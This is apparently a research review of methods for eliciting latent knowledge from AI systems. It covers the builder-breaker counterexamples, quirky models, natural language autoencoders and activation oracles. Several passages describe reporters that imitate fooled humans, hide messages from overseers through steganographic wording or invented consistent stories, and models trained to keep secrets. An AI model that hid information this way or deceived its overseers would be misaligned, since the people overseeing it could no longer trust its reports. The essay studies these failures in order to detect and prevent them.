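Christiano and colleagues judge each idea by a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible base model and a bad reporter that the method would produce from it. The builder can reply that the scenario is inconsistent or that the method would find the good reporter, and otherwise has to propose a new method. The scenario doesn't have to be likely, but the reporter must give a plainly wrong answer to a question that the system understands and has the information to answer correctly. The method must also add little to the resources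 needed to train the base model.

Their usual test case is a base model that works as a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The model takes the start of the video and the planned actions as given and infers the rest, including the end of the video. People have their own network, with variables such as the diamond's location.

Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because a method that works on AI of human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving little time to find another. The standard also lets researchers test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take. But a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, and the method might still work on most real models. Christiano and colleagues expect a practical attempt to use many of the ideas for which they found counterexamples.

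"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers better training data. Someone who operates the vault and secretly tampers with the camera can correctly label scenarios that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter could get these right by simulating a very careful human who checks for every kind of tampering people could think of. AI assistants could help people understand more, but this might take far more resources than training the base model. People could also adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but it might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond. Better data makes the simulated human better informed, but it doesn't make training favour the direct translator.

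In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal won if it overcame every counterexample published by then. The Center then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

### Limits on what the reporter computes

A human simulator has to contain a human's whole model of the world, while a direct translator only has to define human concepts in terms of the base model's variables. A penalty on complexity, such as weight decay or description length, might therefore favour the translator. Training a separate reporter for each question would increase the translator's advantage, because a translator for questions about diamonds needs very few concepts, while a simulator still needs the whole human model.

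The breaker responds by making the base model bigger. The simulator stays the same length, but the translator's length has no obvious upper limit. If the base model describes the vault in terms of physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to objects before it can count the people in the room. This may eventually take a longer program than simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't realistic but point out that the inner workings of existing networks already look complex. A complexity penalty still favours the translator if the base model is small or uses concepts close to human ones.

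One family of prize-winning proposals starts from that easier case. Researchers would train a series of base models, each a little more capable than the last, and penalise only the changes made to the reporter between one model and the next. If the reporter begins as a direct translator, updating it may always be simpler than replacing it with a human simulator. The counterexample is a base model that acquires a completely new way of making predictions. The translator then needs a new part, even if the base model gives the new method little weight at first. Adding a human simulator may be simpler.

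A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the base model has already done. The penalty would also count against the fixed program in the parity example.

However, a translator for a base model with 10¹³ variables might have to read many of them. If a fixed amount of human-level reasoning is enough to answer all the training questions, the simulator eventually becomes faster than the translator. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less damaging than the earlier ones because reasoning about the world can be arbitrarily hard, so a training set with hard enough questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. The questions would have to be hard for the simulator but not for the base model. An encrypted message, for example, could be too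 hard for both. People would also need to know the right answers to label the questions. Christiano and colleagues left the search for such a dataset to further research.

Another penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the activations that the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. A simulator needs the finished video, which the base model computes last. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and covers the camera with a fake picture that later rips. A translator can answer once the base model has computed the theft, but a simulator also needs the rip to predict whether a person would notice. The penalty includes the reporter's own computation because otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest activations and work out everything else itself.

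This penalty fails when the base model determines what people will believe before it determines what is true. For example, a robber might tamper with the camera perfectly and steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, training may produce a reporter that uses it. The penalty still works against a simple simulator that always waits for the finished video.

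Christiano and colleagues also considered two penalties that compare the reporter's behaviour across cases:

- Working with many base models. A translator depends on details of one base model, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal, and gives nonsense when attached to another. A simulator works with any base model that represents the video in the same way, so researchers could penalise reporters that work with many base models. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking for its own base model and giving nonsense if it finds a different one. This check is expensive if the base model takes a long program to describe, but a simulation of atoms can be huge and still follow a few short laws.
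- Inconsistency. In two nearly identical scenarios, tampering may be visible in only one, and a simulator will report it only there. Comparing the answers might expose this. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which set of answers would look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues call the argument for this counterexample far from watertight, and think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

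A related proposal from the prize requires the reporter to be continuous, so that its answers change little when the activations change little. In one example, a robber puts up a fake screen faster each time, until it goes up entirely between two camera frames. The simulator's answer flips at that point, while the direct translator's hardly changes. Training with noise penalizes steep slopes, so it would discourage such a flip. But a base model might store facts as sentences, in which case a large change in the world could change the activations only slightly, by inserting a "not". The direct translator would then be less continuous than the simulator.

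Researchers could also look for the human simulation directly, by giving the reporter's internal activity to another model and penalising the reporter if that activity helps the model predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center objects that a scrambled simulator could give the same answers but be useless for anything else. If human simulation is much simpler than translation, even the scrambled version could be simpler than the translator.

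### Limits on what the reporter reads

Several winning proposals instead limit which activations the reporter receives. The human simulator needs information about what the video shows, while the translator might need only a few intermediate results.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read and is penalized for each one, the careful robber is again a problem, because predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than determining what is true. A more targeted method penalizes the reporter when a reconstructor, a second model that receives the same activations, can predict the observations from them. This should discourage the reporter from reading the video, but the activations needed to predict what people will believe may reveal less of the video than those needed to determine what is true.

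Researchers could remove this choice by assigning each question a small, fixed set of activations, so the reporter couldn't switch to whichever activations gave the quickest answer in a particular case. But this only works if the base model stores each kind of fact in a predictable place. If it stores facts in the order it computes them, the diamond's location might be somewhere different every time, and the reporter couldn't answer.

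A third option is to train many reporters, each on a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. According to the Alignment Research Center, this fails if the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator, because nearly every subset that allows translation may then allow simulation too.

Redundancy makes this more likely. Suppose 100 separate groups of five activations each contain enough of the video for a simulator, and each activation has a 50% chance of being in the subset. A given group is included in full only 1 time in 32, but at least one group is included in full 96% of the time. If the translator needs other activations, only about 4% of the subsets that allow translation rule out simulation. Those few could still be valuable because Christiano and colleagues think that getting one direct translator into such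 a collection would be most of the achievement, though someone would still have to identify it.

### Compressing the base model's state

A separate model can compress the base model's whole state into a code Z, which replaces selected activations as the reporter's only input. Researchers choose a large set of questions, S, and train the compressor to make Z as short as possible while still sufficient to answer them. In another version, a reconstructor tries to recover the observations from Z, and training penalizes the compressor when the reconstructor succeeds. The method is an information bottleneck with the answers to S in place of the label.

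Ideally, Z will hold the facts about the vault without the details of the video. A reporter that lacks those details can't work out exactly when a person would be fooled, so it should do best by reporting the facts. Compression also avoids the trouble with fixed activations, because the compressor can find a fact wherever the base model stores it.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample puts the human simulator inside the compressor:

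1. The compressor reads the predicted observations from the base model's state.
2. It works out how probable a human who saw them would consider each possible world, treating worlds that give the same answers to S as one.
3. It sends the shortest possible code for these beliefs.

Suppose the questions are whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether the vault is closed and whether the alarm is silent. If a thief has doctored the camera feed to look normal, a person would say yes to all three. The code for "all is well" is very short, and a reconstructor can recover only those three answers from it. The compressor has discarded the information about the theft, so even an honest reporter would repeat the human's mistake.

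This code is also shorter than one that leaves the translation to the reporter, because that code would have to include variables that mean nothing to people. A compressor that translated the state itself could send equally short answers, but the length penalty wouldn't favour it over the simulator. The same weakness allows an encoder to compute the parity itself.

However, the Center doubts that the counterexample is computationally feasible. The simplest version has to consider every possible world. With 100 yes-or-no questions, there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, or about 10³⁰. A compressor could not go through them all, so it would need a way to find a short code with less computation.

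Direct translation might shorten the code with less computation, because the base model may already have computed a few facts that determine many answers. If it represents that a robber left with the diamond at noon, that fact determines the answers to questions about the pedestal, the robber's pack and where the diamond was at one o'clock. A reporter that passes on such facts shortens the code without listing possible worlds. A human simulator would have to repeat much of this work in the human's model.

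There may also be approximations to the ideal code that take little computation and don't involve translation. The Center calls assuming they exist a further pessimistic assumption, and agrees that compression makes a bad reporter's job harder. It expects the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and imitate humans in others. That would be better than pure imitation, but people would not know which answers to trust.

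The argument for compression depends on S containing many questions whose answers are related in complicated ways. If S contains only the question about the diamond, there are two possible answers, and the simulator can easily find the best code. Limiting the compressor's computation should also help, as restricting the encoder did for parity, provided the limit still allows enough computation for translation.

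### Making the answers useful to another model

When two scenarios have identical videos but the diamond is missing in only one, the direct translator's answers differ and the human simulator's don't. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the base model's state. But a simulator can use that state as a source of random numbers. It can pick a world that a person would consider possible given the video, and answer as if that world were real. Its answers then vary a lot but are unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

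Many prize-winning proposals therefore reward useful answers instead of varied ones. An auxiliary model uses the reporter's answers for a task, usually predicting the base model's activations, and the reporter earns a reward when the auxiliary model does the task well. Random choices based on the activations might contain plenty of information about them, but extracting it could take a lot of computation. A true answer about the diamond is much easier to use. The proposals are most plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computation, so they reward usable information rather than mutual information.

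The reporter can also hide information in its wording, which is called steganography. If there are 16 ways to phrase each answer without changing its meaning, the choice of phrasing can carry 4 extra bits. Over 100 answers, the phrasing can carry 400 bits about the activations that no human reader would notice.

It can also make up answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose the true answer to such a question is yes 95% of the time. An honest answer then carries 0.286 bits on average, while an arbitrary yes or no that follows a private convention with the auxiliary model can carry a whole bit. The reward would therefore favour the arbitrary answer.

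Researchers can block the simplest versions by allowing only a few possible answers to each question, removing differences in wording and requiring all the answers to be consistent. In the Center's harder counterexample, the reporter gets past these checks by choosing among complete, consistent stories about the world and using the choice to send its message. It might encode the message in its description of events on the far side of the moon, which nothing else in the story depends on. Researchers can avoid asking about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. It isn't clear that a reporter could feasibly encode much information this way, so the Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeats.

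### Reconstructing activations from text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a system close to this proposal at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One language model, the verbalizer, describes a list of activations in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from the description alone. The main difference from the prize proposals is that the verbalizer writes a free-form description instead of answering questions.

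Training minimises the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as

variance explained = 1 − error / error from always guessing the average

They first trained both models on summaries of text written by a third language model, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving, as the steganography objection predicts.

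To look for hidden messages in the final system, they reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and this reduction didn't grow over training. Most of the information was therefore in the descriptions' meaning, not their wording.

These tests don't address the harder counterexample, because a false statement stays false when someone rewords it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones, though both patterns were noisy. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. A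 reconstructor could use such a claim to identify the topic, so reconstruction can reward a false statement, though this is a far milder problem than a deliberate code.

The descriptions could also repeat the original text. The reconstructor is a copy of the base model's early layers with an extra output step, so it could recompute the activations from the full text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quotation, but full repetition was impossible because they limited descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and trained on longer texts. The equivalent for the vault would be a reporter that describes the video in great detail. A powerful auxiliary model could work out a lot from that description, even if the reporter revealed nothing that the base model had concluded about the diamond.

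*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system built by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the two models were communicating, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did.

Further training on reconstruction can even make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found this with the language model Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Over the first 100 training steps, the descriptions improved on every test. By step 500, they had become worse at showing when a book was written and which mathematical technique the model might be using, although reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these facts contribute little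 to reconstruction, so training replaces them with others that contribute more. A reporter trained to help an auxiliary model might likewise leave out whether the diamond is safe, if that fact contributes little to the auxiliary model's task.

### Quirky language models

Experiments can test whether a reporter trained on cases where a model tells the truth still reports the truth in other cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 models. If the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, the model answers as well as it can. If the name is "Bob", it makes systematic mistakes. For example, a model fine-tuned on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and a model fine-tuned on capitals treats a region's largest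 city as its capital.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe could fit the training data by reading either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to output, and these differ only when Bob is wrong.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. To set a floor, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's answers and scored it against the truth, which gave 0.53. A probe trained and tested on Alice's correct answers set the ceiling at 0.87. They then calculated

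gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best probe scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. When the questions weren't divided by difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%.

The table gives the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions. Probes on contrast pairs receive activations from two copies of each question, each followed by a different possible answer. The last two methods learn mostly without labels. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The clustering method uses the direction in which the activations from the two copies differ most.

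| Probe | All models | Mistral 7B, one question format | Mistral 7B, mixed formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68% | 63% | 70% |
| Difference between the averages for true and false | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | 87% | 83% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% | 67% | −1% |
| Clustering of contrast pairs | 54% | 59% | 6% |

Mallen and colleagues write that mixed formats make the model's knowledge harder to extract, but in this table that is mainly true of the methods that learn without labels. Those methods also did worse when trained on all the questions instead of only Alice's easy ones. Contrast-consistent search fell from 54% to 15% and clustering from 54% to 36%, even though learning from unlabelled questions is supposed to be their advantage.

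The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, when tested on the kind of data it was trained on. This is a simple version of the penalty on reading late activations, and it helped in these models. The correct answer could still be read from the later layers, though. Probes trained on correct labels at the final layer scored 0.862 with Bob in the prompt and 0.867 with Alice.

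The results are encouraging, but the bad reporter in this experiment is much easier to avoid than a human simulator. The training data includes some questions that Bob would get wrong, labeled correctly, so a probe that applied Bob's rule would do badly in training, whereas a human simulator would make no mistakes there. A linear probe also can't simulate anyone's reasoning, so it could repeat Bob's mistakes only by reading an answer that the base model had already computed. The experiment therefore tests which of two available answers a simple probe reads, not whether a powerful reporter would compute its own.

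Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answers shouldn't be trusted. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far the outputs on a new question lay from the usual pattern. With the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that every normal question in this test contained the name Alice and every abnormal one the name Bob. A detector could therefore do well just by checking for the name Alice, which probes on the activations could pick up. The paper replaces the two names with 16 names for each role.

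*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes datasets closer to the guarded diamond. Each example has several measurements, such as sensor readings, that are supposed to show whether something is true. In a trusted set of easy examples, the measurements are always right. Elsewhere, tampering can make every measurement positive when the truth is negative. A reporter could get zero loss on the trusted set by learning either the truth or what the measurements show, just as a human simulator can get zero loss in training. The reporter's score is the chance that it ranks a real positive above a fake one. Mallen and colleagues note that the models aren't trained to know the correct answer, so a reporter may fail only because the model didn't know it.

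### Reporters trained with better labels or none

A reporter that never receives human labels has no direct incentive to copy human mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that searches for a logically consistent set of labels, each of which the language model can easily predict from the others. One task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Simulating those annotators would have given about 60%, so the method must have drawn on information in the model that the annotators lacked.

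The method finds whichever concept is most prominent in the model, which may not be the one a researcher wants. In the same paper, it did no better than guessing when used to find a preference for poems that mention the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists prominent features other than truth among the challenges for such methods. What a person would believe could be one of these features, since a model trained on human writing would benefit from representing it. Human beliefs are also often consistent and easy to predict from one another, so the method might find them instead of the truth.

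Another approach is to train the reporter on answers from increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center gave the counterexample of a reporter that learns to simulate an evaluator who is slightly better than any in training but can still be fooled. Researchers can prevent this by labelling each example with the evaluator's level, so that the reporter has to reproduce the mistakes made at every level. But the reporter may then learn how people produced the data at each level, and it could behave badly when given a level that no real evaluator had. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* depends on this kind of extrapolation, which the Center considered unreliable.

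## Language models used as probes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a verbalizer that describes another model's activations in words. Other verbalizers answer any question a researcher types about the activations, so one verbalizer can replace many separate probes.

A verbalizer is also a far more capable probe than a linear classifier. It starts with a language model's general knowledge and some ability to reason, so it can give a correct answer that the base model never computed.

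### How a second model reads activations

To build a verbalizer, researchers put placeholder tokens in a language model's prompt and insert activations from the base model at those positions. The remaining layers process the activations along with the question.

In Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), the researcher copies the activation at one token from the base model into the verbalizer as it runs on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", then lets the verbalizer continue the text. This needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the base model. If the two models differ, the researcher first has to fit a map that converts the base model's activations into the verbalizer's.

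Latent interpretation tuning, which Pan and colleagues introduced in the same year, fine-tunes the verbalizer to read a layer's activations at every token instead of only one. In the training conversations, the base model has standing instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions about those instructions.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, applied the same method to a wider range of training data. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the base model, and it learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

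- Pan and colleagues' questions about standing instructions.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true, adapted from seven existing datasets.
- Context prediction. The oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them.

The oracle adds each activation v to its own activation h at the placeholder:

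h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of the base model's activation but not its length. Karvonen and colleagues add v to h because replacing h with v made the oracle's activations grow excessively during training.

### Two ways to get the same answer

Suppose the base model reads "United States" and a researcher asks the verbalizer about the country's currency. The base model may have retrieved "dollar" when it read the name, and then the verbalizer can find the answer in the activations. But the activations may only identify the words "United States", and the verbalizer may supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Training on context prediction may encourage this, because predicting the tokens before a set of activations teaches the verbalizer to recover the base model's input.

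In the parity example, a verbalizer that could read the 20 bits in A might write them out and count the ones. It would do as well on A as on B, where the base model has already computed the parity. Neither description length nor control tasks would detect that the verbalizer had done this computation itself, just as neither detects it in the fixed program that computes the parity of all 20 bits. The verbalizer also has many other programs.

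In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a problem in practice. They call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. An answer that the verbalizer works out from the recovered text is not privileged, since the researcher already has that text.

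### Baselines without activations

Li and colleagues compared each verbalizer with a baseline on six tasks that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. Each task is to state a fact about a named thing, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The baseline was the same language model given only the original text and the question. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the verbalizers' scores averaged over the base model's first 15 layers. "Tuned" stands for latent interpretation tuning.

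| Task | Llama 3: tuned | Llama 3: Patchscopes | Llama 3: text only | Ministral: tuned | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
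| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither verbalizer beat the baseline on either model. Patchscopes did much worse, even though its scoring was more generous. It inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn, and counts as correct if any of these attempts gives the right answer.

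Li and colleagues write that neither method outperforms the baseline, but the tuned verbalizer did significantly better on both athlete tasks with Llama 3. Its training taught it to answer briefly, which may explain the difference, since an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer.

These scores show that the six tasks can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the base model's conclusions from one that reads only the base model's input. The verbalizer and the base model were copies of the same language model and either could have supplied the answer "dollar", so the scores don't establish that the verbalizers ignored what the base model knew.

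### Recovering the input

A verbalizer can answer from the input text only if it can recover that text from the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues had recovered prompts exactly, but their algorithm used the base model to check every guess. Li and colleagues trained a separate language model on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset to reproduce text directly from Llama 3's activations at layer 15. They then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which never received the activations.

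With activations from every token, this two-step method averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, the same as the tuned verbalizer and the original text. Recovery was less accurate with an activation from only one token, and the best version averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. When Patchscopes had to use the same single layer and make only one attempt, its average fell to about 0.10.

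Li and colleagues write that recovered text always did better than a verbalizer under such matched conditions, but their tables contain exceptions. On the two athlete tasks, the tuned verbalizer scored 0.68 and 0.83 using layer 15, while the ordinary model with recovered text scored 0.58 and 0.76. The activations evidently contain enough of the input to explain most of the verbalizers' success, but the experiment doesn't show that the verbalizers work by recovering the input.

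A verbalizer from another model family would share less knowledge with the model it reads, but it may read the activations too poorly to help show where its answers come from. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, it got between 0% and 20% of the answers right on each task. Llama 3 got between 30% and 83% right when reading its own activations from the same layer.

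### When the two models know different facts

A better test gives the base model facts that the verbalizer doesn't have. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country of origin, a favourite food and a favourite board game. They fine-tuned the base model on these people's biographies and interviews. They then asked verbalizers about activations from prompts that named the person but not the attribute.

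They used three versions of the data. In the first, each person had attributes that their name would suggest. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among people. In the third, the names and the attributes were both made up. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama 3.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Tuned verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
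| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizers did reasonably well only when a stereotype would give the right answer. Most of Patchscopes' 12% on the shuffled version came from sports and board games, where there are few common answers, so one of its many attempts was likely to include the right one. When the base model had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, which means the answers reflected what the name suggested rather than what the base model had learned.

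Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer the facts too, using a larger set of invented people with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The base model's knowledge made no visible difference to accuracy, which averaged 35% for Patchscopes and 24% for the tuned verbalizer when both models had learned the facts, and 37% and 27% when only the verbalizer had. A verbalizer that reported only what the base model knew would have scored zero in the second case.

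This is strong evidence that the verbalizers used their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they missed information they could have read from the activations. A linear probe trained on the same base model's activations averaged only 25%, so the facts may not have been easy to read there. A model that has learned someone's favourite food may not retrieve it every time it processes the person's name. Li and colleagues ran these tests only on models with about 8 billion parameters.

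*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites a similar result for Patchscopes, in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the inserted activation.

### What Activation Oracles can read

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own invented people, because Li and colleagues' data wasn't public. The base model read only "My name is" and the person's name. An untrained copy of the model answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and the fully trained oracles for three open models answered about 14%. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

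The oracles were trained only on the original models' activations, not on the invented facts or on activations from a model that had learned them. Recovering the sentence wouldn't have helped, because the attributes were unrelated to the names. Some of what the base model had learned must therefore have reached the oracle through the activations, though little did in the open models. Those models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly, so they had learned more than the oracles' answers showed.

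Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In a game based on Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the model received an instruction encoded as a string of letters and digits, followed it and refused to reveal it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method.

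They write that nobody could recover any of these secrets from the prompt alone. This is true of the secret word in Taboo, which is stored in the model's weights, but the encoded instruction is in the prompt. An oracle that recovered the encoded string might decode it itself, so only the Taboo result is clear evidence that the oracle can access something the text doesn't contain.

In a further experiment, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. Subtracting removes much of what both models represent about the prompt, so the oracle has less text to recover. The oracle could identify finance as the subject from activations on a harmless prompt when one of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. It scored about 2 out of 5, which means identifying the subject of the fine-tuning without detecting that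 anything is wrong with the model. An earlier method that needed tuning for each task scored the same.

Prompting is sometimes more practical than using an oracle. The oracle matched or beat methods that only prompt the secret-keeping model on just two of the three secret-keeping tasks. In some cases, these prompting methods also did at least as well as the best other methods that use the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting hallucinations.

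### Concepts that an oracle carries but doesn't state

A verbalizer can also fail to report something it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They expected an oracle trained on one of these models to become especially good at reading that model, but found the opposite. The table gives the results for models that were trained only on the word game and would give hints.

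| The oracle learned from | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

When the oracle didn't say the word, linear probes could still identify it from the oracle's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to changes that training made in the oracle's middle and later layers, which turn what it has read into an answer. The oracle probably learned to treat the word as background because it was present in every training example, whatever the question. The effect was smaller in models trained to refuse all requests for the word, and every oracle did worse on those models.

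An oracle could reach these high scores by guessing the secret from the hint, as a human player would, because the activations of a model giving a hint contain the hint's words. The oracle trained on the original model was right 93% of the time in this setting. But it also did well when the hint-giving models produced fixed, uninformative text, so guessing from hints can't fully explain the scores.

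Bersia and Gaintseva also report that linear probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly from the activations of the models that hid it. They point out that the training and test data both included activations from the same fine-tuned models. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise the model instead of the word.

If an oracle gives no useful answer about a hidden goal, an auditor can't conclude that the activations contain no information about that goal. The failure is even weaker evidence that the information is absent if the oracle learned from the model being audited.

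### How far to trust an answer

An oracle doesn't indicate how sure it is, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. The comparison used the Taboo game with 20 secret words, four oracles built on models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, and 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle.

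A good confidence score is calibrated, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The methods differ in what the auditor has to supply:

- Forced choice scores each of the 20 candidate words by the probability that the oracle gives it. This was the most accurate method on every oracle, sometimes with more than double the accuracy of free text, and best separated right answers from wrong ones. The auditor must know the candidates in advance.
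- Repeated sampling asks the same question 20 times and uses the share of samples that give the commonest answer. This had the best calibration for free text. Five secret words with known answers were enough to set the amount of randomness.
- Answer probability uses the probability that the oracle assigned to its answer. With more labelled examples to rescale it, this was about as well calibrated as repeated sampling, and it needs only one answer.
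- A choice among five labels, from "very low" to "very high", gave some useful information when the researchers read the labels' probabilities directly.
- A number from 0 to 100, written by the oracle itself, was useless. One oracle gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while repeated sampling gave 75% and 10%.

Forced choice helps because an oracle answering freely often puts much of its probability on generic words such as "secret", so its free answer can understate what it has read from the activations. The choice of layer matters at least as much. On one of the larger models, the oracle was right 6% of the time using activations from halfway through the network and 41% of the time using those from three-quarters of the way through.

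Calibration doesn't show where an answer came from. In the Taboo game, a right answer depends on the activations, so confidence in the answer is also confidence that the oracle used them. In Li and colleagues' tests, a verbalizer could be confident about an attribute because it had learned the fact in its own training, and repeated sampling would give the same answer. An auditor would still need a control with questions the base model can't answer without the activations.

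### Concepts and text as bottlenecks

Several newer designs put a bottleneck between the activations and the answer, or check the answer by trying to reconstruct the activations from it. In Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoders, an encoder passes only 16 concepts per token to a language model. The encoder never receives the question, so it can do little work specific to that question, but nothing limits what the language model does with the concepts.

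The channel also has enough capacity to carry the input text. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey up to 196 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. The system can report the base model's assumptions about a user, which shows that the concepts keep the relevant information. But a decoder could also recover the text and infer the user's age or gender from it.

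In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, the bottleneck is a written description from which a second model has to rebuild the activation. A 500-token description can carry up to about 8,500 bits, so it restricts the form of the information much more than the amount. Unlike an ordinary verbalizer, this one is tested on reconstruction. If it adds a fact that the base model hasn't represented, the rebuilt activation should, in principle, move further from the original. In practice, false claims often survive because many of them have little effect on the reconstruction.

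Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks with known answers to check whether the descriptions became more informative over training. The descriptions did improve, although one score rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, which is the weakness Li and colleagues found in earlier tests. They therefore use the scores to compare versions of their system, not to show that it reads anything beyond the text.

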